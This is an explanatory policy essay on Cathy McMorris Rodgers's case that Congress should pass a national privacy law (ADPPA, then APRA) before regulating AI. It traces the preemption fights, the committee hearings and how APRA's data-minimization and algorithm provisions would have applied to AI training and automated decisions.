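# Cathy McMorris Rodgers's argument that a federal privacy law should come before AI regulation

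## Her role in Congress and the privacy bills behind the argument

Cathy McMorris Rodgers is a Republican who represented eastern Washington State in the US House of Representatives from 2005 to 2025. In her last two years in office, she chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and used the post to argue that Congress should pass a national data privacy law before writing rules for artificial intelligence. The argument grew out of a privacy bill she helped negotiate in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bill's sponsors wanted to fix the rather odd state of American privacy law.

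A House bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject, and the committee's chair largely decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. A national privacy law would almost certainly have to pass through the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee's *Jurisdiction* page lists privacy, data security and consumer protection, along with health care, drug safety, nuclear power, broadcasting and the internet. The committee also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce most of the privacy bills discussed here.

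McMorris Rodgers became the committee's senior Republican, or "ranking member", in January 2021, when Democrats held the House and Frank Pallone of New Jersey was chair. They swapped roles in January 2023, after Republicans won the majority. She was the first woman to chair the committee, as The Hill noted in *GOP committee chair announces retirement from House*. In February 2024 she announced she would not run again, and she left Congress on January 3, 2025. By then, her second large privacy bill, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), had failed without a full committee vote.

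### Sector laws and state laws

The European Union has a privacy law that applies to nearly every business, but the United States has no equivalent. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of data, an approach that lawyers call "sectoral", according to *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. One law covers medical records held by doctors and insurers, another covers credit reports, and a third covers data that websites gather from young children. Fitzgerald and Bernstein (2023) called the gaps between these laws "massive" in *Full of Holes*, an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC.

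Graham Mudd gave the House committee an everyday example of such a gap in March 2023. He had spent more than ten years helping to build Meta's advertising business before co-founding a privacy technology company. He told the members that he was renovating his house and had been spending a lot of time on sites like Home Depot's. Most companies that advertise online, including Home Depot, put tracking software from dozens of advertising platforms on their sites. The trackers pass along what a visitor looks at and buys, and the platforms can combine this data from millions of sites into a very detailed profile. No doctor, bank or credit bureau is involved, so the sector laws mostly do not apply. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in general, but under a statute that long predates the internet.

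A comprehensive privacy law covers personal data across the whole economy, unlike laws limited to one sector such as health or finance. Under such a law, Home Depot's website and a dating app would have the same basic duties to their users.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law, so states have passed their own. Federal privacy laws for particular sectors generally allow state rules, and California was the first state to act. Delaware's governor signed a privacy law on September 11, 2023, bringing the total to 12 or 13 states, depending on the count. Jones Day's *Delaware Becomes 12th State to Enact a Comprehensive Data Privacy Law* (2023) gave the lower number. Another law firm, White & Case, listed the same states plus Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue and so may not count as comprehensive. The Free State Foundation's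 *Delaware Privacy Law Makes a Dozen* (2023) treated the disagreement over the number of laws as evidence that businesses had reason to complain about a patchwork.

There are now 23 or 24 state privacy laws, depending on the source. Jones (2026) counts 23 in *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*, a release from a technology trade association, and the legal blog Byte Back (2026) gives 24. Both list the same four additions for 2026 (Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont), so they must differ about an older law, probably Florida's. The older laws also keep changing. Delaware's first applied to businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, but that threshold drops to 10,000 in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*.

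### The bargain of 2022

Two disputes had blocked a national privacy law for years. One was about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. If Congress passed a privacy law that preempted Delaware's, a company in Delaware would follow the federal rules, and the state could no longer enforce its own, even where they were stricter. The other dispute was about a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law without waiting for a regulator. With that right, a woman whose health app illegally sold her data could sue the company herself. Delaware's law gives her no such right, and only the state's Department of Justice can enforce it.

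Republicans generally wanted a federal law to preempt state privacy laws and disliked private lawsuits, while Democrats tended to take the opposite positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) shows how far apart the parties started. A draft released in November 2021 by the committee's Republicans, whose senior member was McMorris Rodgers, would have preempted state privacy laws and allowed no private suits. A bill from Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, allowed private suits and preempted only state laws that protected people less than the bill did. The obvious compromise was to give each party what it cared about most. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, recalls that he and colleagues at the Brookings Institution,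 a Washington think tank, proposed such a "grand bargain" in 2020.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) put that trade into a bill. The talks began among the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate commerce committees, known in Washington as the "four corners". Cantwell did not join the resulting draft, which the other three, Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, published on June 3, 2022. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *House and Senate Leaders Release Bipartisan Discussion Draft* (2022) described it as the first comprehensive privacy proposal with support from both parties in both chambers.

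ADPPA's central rule was data minimization, which would have limited companies to collecting, using and keeping personal data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a service the person had asked for, or to one of seventeen listed purposes. A flashlight app, for instance, could not have recorded its users' location, because a flashlight works without it. Most earlier American privacy rules relied on notice and consent, a system Pallone called "coercive", in which the company publishes a policy, the user clicks "accept", and nearly anything in the policy becomes allowed.

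The bill would also have given people the right to see, correct and delete their data. It would have banned targeted advertising to anyone the company knew to be under 17 and created an FTC registry of data brokers (companies that trade in personal data they did not collect from the people it describes). With a single request, a person could have told all the registered brokers to stop collecting their data. The bill would also have prohibited discriminatory uses of personal data and required the largest data holders to assess their algorithms for harm.

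Both parties made concessions. Democrats got a private right of action, but it would have begun only two years after enactment. People who wanted to sue would first have had to notify the FTC or their state attorney general, and in some cases give the company a chance to fix the problem. Republicans got preemption, but the bill preserved sixteen categories of state law and some particular statutes, including the Illinois law on biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. It would still have displaced the main privacy law in each of the five states that then had one: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia.

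The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, according to its official record, *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022), though the trade press has also reported the count as 50–2. All 24 Republicans who voted supported it, as did 29 of the 31 Democrats. The margin was unusually wide for a bill that would have regulated most of the economy, and McMorris Rodgers cited it repeatedly over the following year.

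### California and the missing floor vote

Both no votes came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Eshoo had offered an amendment to let states go further than the federal law. "I had my head handed to me on a platter," she told the Los Angeles Times for *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022). Pallone opposed the amendment because it would have undone the trade and lost Republican votes. Two Republicans on the committee had said they would reconsider their support if the preemption terms changed.

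The bill then needed a vote of the full House, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who controlled the schedule, was also from California. In early September 2022 she said that ADPPA did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and that states must be able to respond to rapid changes in technology. According to Duball, in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, a report for the privacy profession's trade association, Pelosi would not hold a vote on the bill in its current form. She left room for a revised version and promised to work with Pallone on it. McMorris Rodgers answered that the state that produced Big Tech and its "societal ills" should not set the rules for everyone else, and that preemption was "essential".

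California's law was stronger than ADPPA in some respects. Ashkan Soltani, who ran the state's privacy agency, pointed out that Californians could opt out of programs that use AI to profile them, a right they would lose under preemption. But California let individuals sue only over data breaches, while ADPPA would have given them a much broader right to sue. Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer, thought the federal bill was stronger than California's law and a large gain for the other 49 states. Kirk Nahra, another privacy lawyer, thought the gap between the two was much smaller than Pelosi's comments implied. He suggested a compromise in which states would wait five or ten years before they could go beyond the federal rules.

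Nahra's idea at least addressed California's stronger objection, which was more about the future than the bill's 2022 text. The state's attorney general and nine others objected to Congress that ADPPA would limit how far privacy rights could go. A preemptive law keeps protection roughly where Congress sets it, and Congress rarely revisits these subjects. Supporters could answer that most Americans at the time had no comprehensive protection to lose. Forty-eight public interest groups urged Pelosi to advance the bill, warning that failure might stall progress for years.

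The committee approved ADPPA 53–2, but the bill never reached the House floor because of preemption, the part that McMorris Rodgers was least willing to give up. The committee filed its formal report on December 30, 2022, four days before that Congress ended and its unfinished bills died. Pelosi was only partly to blame, since Cantwell, who chaired the committee that would have received the bill in the Senate, had said it had "major enforcement holes." Kerry observes that waiting has made preemption harder to achieve, because every new state law gives more officials something to defend.

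### The hearings of 2023

As chair, McMorris Rodgers started again with hearings. The first, early in 2023, was about privacy and competition with China. The second, on March 1, was about what a national standard should contain, and on March 23 the chief executive of TikTok was due to testify. By April 27 the committee had reached its sixth hearing of the year on privacy and data security. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, noted that the March 1 session was the committee's 31st on consumer privacy in five years.

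McMorris Rodgers's case at these hearings was mostly about data brokers, large technology companies and children. "Right now, there are no robust protections," she said on March 1, according to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript*, published on Tech Policy Press. She mentioned AI in only one sentence. In April she turned to the sector laws, many of which she said were written in that same hearing room. She wanted to keep them and put a national standard underneath, because she expected companies to exploit any remaining gaps. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C’s Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy* also records that she wanted the FTC to be "the preeminent data protection agency in the world", but at the direction of Congress, and that she objected to its efforts to write rules on its own.

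She also planned to change the bill. After the March 1 hearing, she told her hometown newspaper that ADPPA would be the "base bill", with "some changes in light of the Republicans having the majority". The Spokesman-Review's *McMorris Rodgers promises congressional action on data privacy* does not list those changes, but it reports that she intended to leave out technology companies' legal protections and their alleged bias against conservatives. She was unhappy about both, but planned to handle them separately because neither issue had the bipartisan support that a privacy law would need.

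Lawsuits against businesses were a likely target for revision, since the Republican draft of 2021 had allowed no private suits. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the subcommittee, raised the matter in his opening statement on March 1. He wanted businesses that followed the rules to be safe from "government overreach and frivolous litigation", and he worried about small startups receiving punitive letters over practices that no clear rule forbade. McMorris Rodgers did not mention lawsuits in her opening statement, and she did not insist on removing them from the bill she unveiled with Cantwell in 2024, which still had a limited private right of action.

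By the summer of 2023, the committee had held its hearings, but no successor to ADPPA had appeared. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had become famous, and members of Congress wanted to know what to do about it. On September 13, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, held the first of his "AI Insight Forums", closed-door meetings on how Congress should handle AI. Delaware's governor had signed that state's privacy law two days earlier. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the forum, and more than 60 senators went to listen.

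## What she said about privacy and AI, and how the argument fits together

Six days after Schumer's forum, McMorris Rodgers addressed about 180 privacy professionals at a conference in Washington in a prerecorded speech. With chief executives traveling to the capital to talk about AI, she feared that Congress would neglect "the foundation for any AI efforts", by which she meant national protections for how companies collect, transfer and store personal data. She called it "paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation", according to The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'*. The Record placed the speech at a conference of the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, but the IAPP's *US Rep. McMorris Rodgers* (2023) gives the event as Forum Global's Data Privacy Conference USA. The IAPP is probably right, since it would know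 if the conference was its own.

Much of the speech repeated complaints she had been making all year about small businesses facing conflicting state laws and social media companies making money from children's data. Her spokesman, Sean Kelly, tied her case for a privacy law to AI more directly. He criticized Schumer's forum for focusing on "controls, and even licensing" and not adequately covering the personal data that goes into AI applications without people's knowledge. He said McMorris Rodgers wanted data minimization to stop large technology companies from collecting unlimited data "so they can feed it to their AI algorithms". His comments appear in *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation*, a Roll Call article reprinted by the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

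### The hearings on AI

On October 18, 2023, a subcommittee held the first of the committee's AI hearings that fall. McMorris Rodgers also counted it as the seventh on data privacy. "Data is the lifeblood of artificial intelligence," she said, and a national privacy standard was the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future", according to the law-firm blog Privacy World. By mid-November she had also written an op-ed for Bloomberg Law with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. They urged Congress to pass a privacy law to set the stage for AI regulation, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023). Obernolte had already taken that position in May, in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (2023).

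The November hearings covered particular industries. At the November 14 hearing on communications networks, she responded to President Biden's new executive order on AI. The next, on November 29, was about health care. Announcing it with Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the health subcommittee, she said that data that feeds AI and could identify someone should not be collected, used or shared without consent. Vote Smart's *Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2023) records two other worries, that AI might replace doctors' clinical judgment and that it might indiscriminately limit access to care. A privacy law would do little about either; a hospital, for example, could handle every record lawfully and still use software in place of its doctors' judgment.

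In a statement on December 4, she said the hearings had reinforced her view that a national privacy standard was "foundational" to American leadership in AI. She also warned that "unilateral, one-size-fits-all regulations" might hamper innovation. Axios, which published the statement, noted that she and Pallone still had not reintroduced ADPPA.

The full committee held its own AI hearing on December 13, with officials from the departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services. She and Pallone both called for a national privacy standard to set the stage for AI regulation, according to Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023). Her staff's eleven-page memo to members, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed privacy first among the policy issues but also covered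 power grids, robocalls, drug development, health care fraud and biological weapons.

She said less about AI when she had a bill to promote. On May 23, 2024, she asked a subcommittee to advance APRA, and her opening remarks did not mention AI. She talked about apps that share people's location, companies that track their searches, and her fears for her three children online. She also called the current state of the internet "digital tyranny" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*, 2024). Cantwell, her partner on the bill, did connect it with AI at a hearing that year, which is summarized in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Warn Senators AI is Upping the Urgency for Federal Privacy Law*. For McMorris Rodgers, AI seems to have been an additional reason to pass a law she already wanted.

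### Four premises

These statements are short, and they overlap a good deal. Put together, they make roughly this argument:

1. AI depends on personal data.
2. Limits on collecting and using personal data therefore limit the harm that AI can do.
3. A single national standard would also help the United States compete with China and spare companies a patchwork of state laws.
4. So Congress should pass the privacy law before it writes rules for AI.

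Premise 1 is less obvious than it sounds, because the "data" in her "lifeblood" remark covers more than personal data. Her staff wrote in the December memo that companies with large-scale models mostly rely on material copied from the internet, much of it public. They added that people's personal information had often ended up in training data that way. Even so, a model's abilities may not depend very much on that information.

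Premise 2 holds for some harms and fails for others. The memo describes an exercise in which MIT students with no science background spent an hour with chatbots and came away with a list of four viruses capable of causing a pandemic, a method for making them, and suggestions for getting past order screening. Limits on collecting personal data would not have affected this.

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, they show only that Congress should pass a privacy law. They would be just as true if it passed AI rules on the same day. To show that privacy should come first, the argument needs another premise. The September speech contains a possible one, that Congress has limited attention and AI might use it all up. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had much the same concerns but, according to MeriTalk, wanted to bring back the privacy bill and add AI to it.

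### Competition with China

McMorris Rodgers cited China in her case for a privacy law before she cited AI. She called for one national standard at a February 2023 hearing on economic competition with China, according to the R Street Institute's *House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce Hearing Overview*. Brookings' *How privacy legislation can help address AI* recounts that when TikTok's chief executive testified in March, she was one of many members who treated the app's data collection as part of a broader problem online. By October she was applying this argument to AI. The Washington Times (2023) reported her saying that the country had to take a commanding lead over China, and that Americans' data would be at greater risk if Congress passed no national privacy standard or let China lead.

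That sentence conflates a worry about espionage with one about which country builds the better AI. A privacy law would affect the two quite differently.

The espionage worry is fairly easy to connect with privacy, because if American companies collect less data about Americans, foreign governments have less to buy or steal. In March 2024, after a classified briefing, the committee took up two bills at unusually short notice. H.R. 7521 was meant to push TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, into selling the app. H.R. 7520, which Pallone and McMorris Rodgers had introduced that week, prohibited data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data, such as their location and health information, to foreign adversaries. Pallone said there were no restrictions at the time on who could buy it. In the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Legislation to Protect American Data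 and National Security from Foreign Adversaries* (2024), McMorris Rodgers described the data-broker bill as a step toward comprehensive privacy. The bill became law in April.

The data-broker law closed the most direct route, in which a Chinese buyer pays for the records, but it did not stop anyone from gathering the data. A broker could still sell the same location histories to an American advertiser, and Chinese hackers might then steal them from the advertiser. Data minimization would have reduced how much data was collected, so a comprehensive law still had some security value after April 2024, though less than before.

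The episode is also a little in tension with premise 4. Pallone told the committee that comprehensive protections were the real answer, but that Congress should do what it could in the meantime. McMorris Rodgers evidently agreed, since she co-sponsored the bill without insisting that a comprehensive law come first. Congress dealt with a narrow, urgent data problem in under two months while the comprehensive law remained stalled.

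The worry about competition is harder to connect with privacy, and here her premises conflict. If data is the lifeblood of AI, then a law that restricts data will restrict AI, including the useful kinds. The RealClearMarkets opinion piece *Beware Efforts to Legislate Online Privacy Rights* (2024) attacked APRA on these grounds and warned that it would give up America's competitive edge over China. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute argued more generally to Obernolte and other members of Congress that privacy policy should focus on harm and specific bad actions. Data minimization instead restricts collection before anybody has shown harm. McMorris Rodgers accepted part of this reasoning herself, since she was among the critics who thought that copying the EU's privacy law would hurt small American businesses.

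One reply came from Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, who thought privacy would be the foundation of the trust that AI needs for people to adopt it widely. Joaquin Perez Catalan, a Spanish data protection official, argued that rules sometimes steer companies toward better technology. His example was Shazam, the app that identifies songs. It may pick up a nearby conversation, but it isolates the music and sends only that to its servers. Both replies are plausible, but neither includes a measurement of how privacy law affects AI development.

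A strict law would probably affect American developers very unevenly. A company that trains advertising models on people's browsing histories could lose a lot, while one that trains a chatbot mostly on public web pages might be barely affected, provided the law did not cover public information. So it is reasonable to think that the United States could pass a privacy law and keep its lead over China. McMorris Rodgers went further, claiming that the law would help cement that lead, and she based this mostly on the patchwork of state laws.

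### The cost of the patchwork

A company that operates nationwide has to work out which state privacy laws apply to it, where they differ, and how to handle the differences. In May 2024 McMorris Rodgers counted 18 such laws. She said a company had told her the week before that it might have to pull out of certain states because it could not comply with conflicting standards, but she did not name the company or specify the conflict. Large AI developers can afford lawyers in every state, so if differing state laws do hold back American AI, they probably do so mainly by holding back small firms.

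Her staff asserted in the December memo that the patchwork was "hampering AI developers, innovators, and creators". The footnote to that sentence cites a tracker of state privacy bills, which can show that there are many laws but not that any of them has slowed an AI developer down. The claim may still be true, and businesses acted as though they believed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the committee in November that a single national standard was vital for the country to remain a leader in AI. TechNet (2023), a technology trade group, sent a letter the day before the December hearing asking for both a federal privacy law and policies to keep the United States ahead in AI, evidently seeing no conflict between them.

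Industry support was conditional, however. The Chamber wanted "full preemption", with no exceptions for the states. ADPPA would have left many kinds of state law in place, reducing the patchwork but not ending it.

Privacy advocates also wanted a national law. Alan Butler, who runs the advocacy group EPIC, appeared on a panel with a Chamber official at the September conference, and both asked for one. Butler complained that state laws vary in strength and that many raise as many questions as they answer. He thought ADPPA was strong enough to justify what advocates had conceded to get it. So business groups and advocates could agree on one standard while disagreeing about how strict it should be, and its strictness would determine the effect on AI developers.

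### Pallone's version

Pallone also put privacy before AI rules, in words very similar to hers. On October 18, he said privacy legislation must be "the bedrock of any AI regulation". But he said the privacy law had to include algorithmic accountability as well as data minimization (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation*, 2023). Algorithmic accountability requires companies to examine what their automated systems do to people and answer for the results.

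The condition matters because of the harms Pallone had in mind. He said AI systems had discriminated against women applying for jobs and against people of color in the housing market. Limits on data collection would not prevent that kind of harm, because an employer can cause it with data it collected properly, such as applicants' own résumés. He also wanted developers to run every test they could before deploying a model, a demand he repeated in December in the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). His privacy law would therefore have already contained a fair amount of AI regulation, so passing it first would delay AI regulation much less.

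McMorris Rodgers had backed ADPPA and its algorithm assessments, so she did not oppose algorithmic accountability on principle. In April 2023 she said that large technology companies would have to assess how their algorithms amplify harmful content, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. But when she discussed AI that fall, she focused on data. In 2024 she dropped the civil rights provision from APRA, which dealt with discrimination, the harm Pallone had repeatedly raised. Kerry recounts that the bill lost Democratic support as a result.

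### Biden's order and the light touch

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks. The Department of Energy, for example, was to deal with AI threats to critical infrastructure, and the Department of Commerce was to write guidance on marking AI-generated content. Developers of systems that could threaten national or economic security faced new transparency requirements.

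McMorris Rodgers's response two weeks later was partly favorable. She said she agreed with Biden that the best way to secure American leadership in AI was to enact a privacy and data security law first. Biden had issued the order without waiting for such a law. But she thought the order placed "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers, and she would have preferred a "light touch and market-driven approach", according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden's AI executive order*. Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, praised the order for holding developers accountable, and Pallone also welcomed it.

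McMorris Rodgers wanted light regulation of AI while promoting one of the most demanding privacy bills Congress had ever considered. These positions are consistent if premise 2 is right and most of the harm from AI comes from the misuse of personal data, because a strong privacy law would then deal with most of it and leave little for AI rules to do. For the rest, she seems to have preferred that existing agencies work within their own fields, judging by her objection to one-size-fits-all rules and by the title of the December hearing, "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation". The argument's weak point is that many of the harms on her own staff's list do not come from the misuse of personal data, so light regulation of AI would have to be enough to deal with them.

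Calling a privacy law a "first step" also implies that there will be a second. In May 2024, McMorris Rodgers said APRA would be a "strong foundation from which to layer on other important policies", and she named the Kids Online Safety Act, which the subcommittee was considering the same day, as the next step on children's safety. In her reported statements on AI from the fall of 2023, she named no equivalent bill.

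## What a privacy law would change about AI training and automated decisions

McMorris Rodgers named no AI bill to follow her privacy law, so any protection she offered against AI had to come from the privacy law itself. Her first two premises were that AI depends on personal data and that limiting the data therefore limits the harm. The text of APRA, which she began promoting only months after making the argument, is a fair test of both premises.

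The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) began as a discussion draft dated April 9. A second House draft followed on May 21, and McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill, H.R. 8818, on June 25, with Pallone, Bilirakis and Schakowsky as co-sponsors. The main rules on collecting data remained in all three versions, but the rules on what algorithms may do to people did not.

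### Rules for training data

Developers get personal data for training from several sources, which APRA would have treated very differently. *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023), a letter that the Center for Democracy and Technology sent to the committee's leaders the day before the October 18 hearing, lists public sources, data brokers, companies that specialize in training sets, and developers' own customers.

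APRA was strictest about a company's own customers. Its central rule let a company collect, use, keep or pass on "covered data" only as far as was "necessary, proportionate, and limited" to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 permitted purposes. Covered data meant information that identifies a person or could reasonably be linked to a person or their device. ADPPA had worked in almost the same way, and the Congressional Research Service noted that APRA borrowed substantially from it.

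Training an AI model was not one of the 17 purposes, but some training would have fit under them. An online shop could have trained a fraud detector on its customers' orders, because preventing fraud was on the list. A music service could have argued that it needed people's listening histories to make the recommendations they signed up for. But a company that wanted to build an unrelated product from its customers' records would have had to de-identify them first, so that nobody could reasonably work out whose they were. It would also have had to promise publicly not to reverse the process, and to bind anyone who received the data to the same promise. The data would then no longer have been covered, and the company could have trained on it freely.

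This partly delivers the limit on data for AI that McMorris Rodgers's spokesman promised in 2023. Companies could not have gathered personal data just to have more training data. They could have reused data gathered for another lawful reason, once they had de-identified it. How much this would restrict a developer depends on the data. A table of purchases is still useful without names, but a person's emails or daily movements may identify them even after the company removes their name.

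A company generally needed consent only to transfer sensitive data to another company, and the minimization rule alone governed most in-house use. Sensitive data included health information, precise location, private messages, and profiles of a person's activity across websites. The rules for targeted advertising were stricter because the permitted purpose for it excluded sensitive data, so advertising platforms would have had trouble using the cross-site profiles that Graham Mudd described to the committee.

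Face scans, fingerprints and genetic data had the strongest protection, because a company needed consent even to collect them. CDT's letter gives Clearview AI as an example of an AI company this would have affected. Clearview gathered billions of pictures of faces from the internet and built a system that can identify almost anyone. APRA did not treat a photograph as biometric information, but it did treat a map of someone's face made from a photograph that way, even if the photograph was public. Clearview would have needed permission from the people in its database, except perhaps when working as a government contractor.

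Data brokers would also usually have needed a person's consent to sell sensitive data, and a developer that bought it could have used it only for the purpose the person had agreed to. The April draft kept ADPPA's provision letting a person stop all registered brokers from collecting their data with a single request, and by June the bill had added a "Delete My Data" request. CDT worried that foreign governments could buy detailed information about Americans, train models on it, and then target Americans with personalized content. The data-broker law of April 2024 had already addressed the most direct version of this risk.

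Another provision dealt with companies that change their terms to train AI on data that users have already given them. A company making such a change, if it was significant, would have had to warn people in advance and let them opt out, and people could have sued if it did not. They could not have sued over the minimization rule, which the June bill left to the FTC and the states to enforce.

People could also have told a company to delete their data, and large companies would normally have had 30 days to do it. Deleting the original record would not necessarily have removed the information from a model already trained on it, because language models sometimes repeat names, addresses or phone numbers from their training text. The right applied to data that a company "retained", and it is unclear whether a court would have counted the numbers inside a trained model. Even if it had, the company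 could have refused when deletion was "demonstrably impracticable" because of technological limits or prohibitive cost, as long as it explained why. Retraining a large model to remove one person's data might well have qualified.

### Rules for automated decisions

Minimization does much less to stop a company from misusing data it may legally hold. CDT's letter describes an analysis in which Xerox tried to predict which employees would stay. People who lived far from the office were more likely to quit, but they also tended to come from lower-income neighborhoods, so Xerox decided not to screen applicants by commuting time. An employer needs to know where its staff live, so a rule against unnecessary data would still have let Xerox keep their addresses.

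The April draft's "Civil rights and algorithms" section prohibited companies from using covered data in ways that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in access to goods or services. It also required algorithmic impact assessments, documented reviews of the harm an automated system could do and the steps taken to prevent it.

Companies with at least $250 million in revenue and data on millions of people would have had to write an assessment every year if they used an algorithm that posed a serious enough risk of harm. They would have had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, outputs and training data, and explain how they were reducing harms such as unequal access to housing, jobs, health care or credit, and unequal effects by political party registration. Smaller companies that knowingly built an algorithm for important decisions about people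 would only have had to review its design and training data before deploying it. Companies would have had to send all of these assessments and reviews to the FTC within 30 days, but would not have needed its approval to go ahead.

The draft bill would also have let people opt out when companies use algorithms for decisions about housing, employment, health care, credit, education, insurance or access to public places, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*. The Congressional Research Service listed this as a difference from ADPPA, which banned discrimination and required algorithm assessments but had no comparable opt-out. The May version went further and let people ask for a human to make the decision, according to the National Law Review.

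| | April 9 draft | May 21 draft | June 25 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory uses of data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opt-out from automated decisions | Yes | Yes, with a right to ask for a human | No |
| Algorithms covered | Any that use personal data to make or assist decisions, including ranking and recommending content | Only those used for important decisions, such as on housing, jobs or credit | None |

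Even the April version had a large gap, because APRA did not count employee information, including job applications, as covered data. The law would probably not have applied to Xerox's analysis or to most employers' screening of applicants, although discrimination against women applying for jobs was one of Pallone's own examples of the problems with AI.

The May draft's narrower definition left out the ranking of social media feeds, which a year earlier McMorris Rodgers had wanted large companies to assess. The June bill then dropped everything else in the table, including the definitions of "covered algorithm" and "consequential decision". It still required large companies to assess privacy risks every two years, but not to check whether an algorithm was unfair. The bill no longer prohibited discrimination, though it still included it in the definition of a "substantial privacy harm", a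 category that let people avoid forced arbitration.

### The civil rights objection

The cuts turned many of the bill's likely supporters against it. On June 25, 56 groups asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore what it had removed. They wrote that without civil rights protections, a privacy bill "will not meaningfully protect us from the most serious abuses of our data", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024). The advocacy group Free Press gave the main reason in *Last-Minute Changes to New Privacy Bill Eliminate Essential Civil-Rights Safeguards* (2024), which is that a company can collect information for a necessary purpose and then use it to discriminate. This is also the most serious problem with premise 2.

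The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the new draft "worse than no bill", partly because it would have displaced state consumer protections while exempting credit bureaus and debt collectors. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objected to another change, which excluded data that stays on a person's own device. He called it a "massive loophole" that would grow as phones and computers ran more AI themselves (Axios, *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act*, 2024). The owner had to have a way to see, correct and delete the excluded data, but the minimization rule would not have limited how much data the software gathered on the device or what it inferred about the owner.

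Axios suggested that the algorithm provisions may have been cut to satisfy Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Pallone stayed on as a sponsor, although he had said the previous October that a privacy law must include algorithmic accountability, and the June bill no longer did.

A reasonable argument for the June version is that other laws already prohibit much of this discrimination. The bill left federal civil rights law in place and expressly preserved state civil rights laws. MacCleery (2024), in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, accepted that existing laws bar discrimination in housing, employment and credit, but argued that even those laws are poorly enforced. Assessments would have helped with enforcement, because someone denied an apartment by an automated decision can rarely see the decisions made about other applicants, and so has little evidence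 to bring to a court or an agency.

The provisions returned in a separate bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), which proposed rules on discrimination and on evaluating algorithms before and after deployment. Rules that had been part of a proposed privacy law in April 2024 were now AI regulation, so how much a privacy law does about AI depends a good deal on which rules legislators treat as privacy rules.

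### A lender, a chatbot and a break-in

Suppose a lender trains a model on its customers' location histories to predict who will default. Precise location is sensitive, and a loan does not normally require a record of where the borrower goes. Predicting defaults is not a permitted purpose under the privacy law. Preventing fraud is, but most people who fail to repay a loan have not committed fraud. The lender could argue that judging risk is part of making a loan, but it would have to show that this required tracking people. It would probably fail, and the law would then apply to both the training data and the use of the model on new applicants.

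However, the lender might be exempt. The June bill did not apply to activities governed by certain federal laws, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Gramm-Leach-Bliley mainly regulates financial companies' privacy notices and how they secure and share customer information, and it has no comparable minimization rule. If a court decided that it governed the location histories, APRA would not cover their use in training or in lending decisions. The lender would still have to obey the laws against discrimination in credit, which matter here because where people spend their time can reveal their race.

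APRA would have let a developer train a language model on public web posts without a permitted purpose, because the bill excluded publicly available information. That included anything on a website open to all members of the public, even if the site charged a fee or required a login. People could not have used APRA to get their open-forum posts deleted from the training set. Posts they had restricted to friends would still have been protected, and the June bill extended this protection to people who had merely left a restrictive default setting in place.

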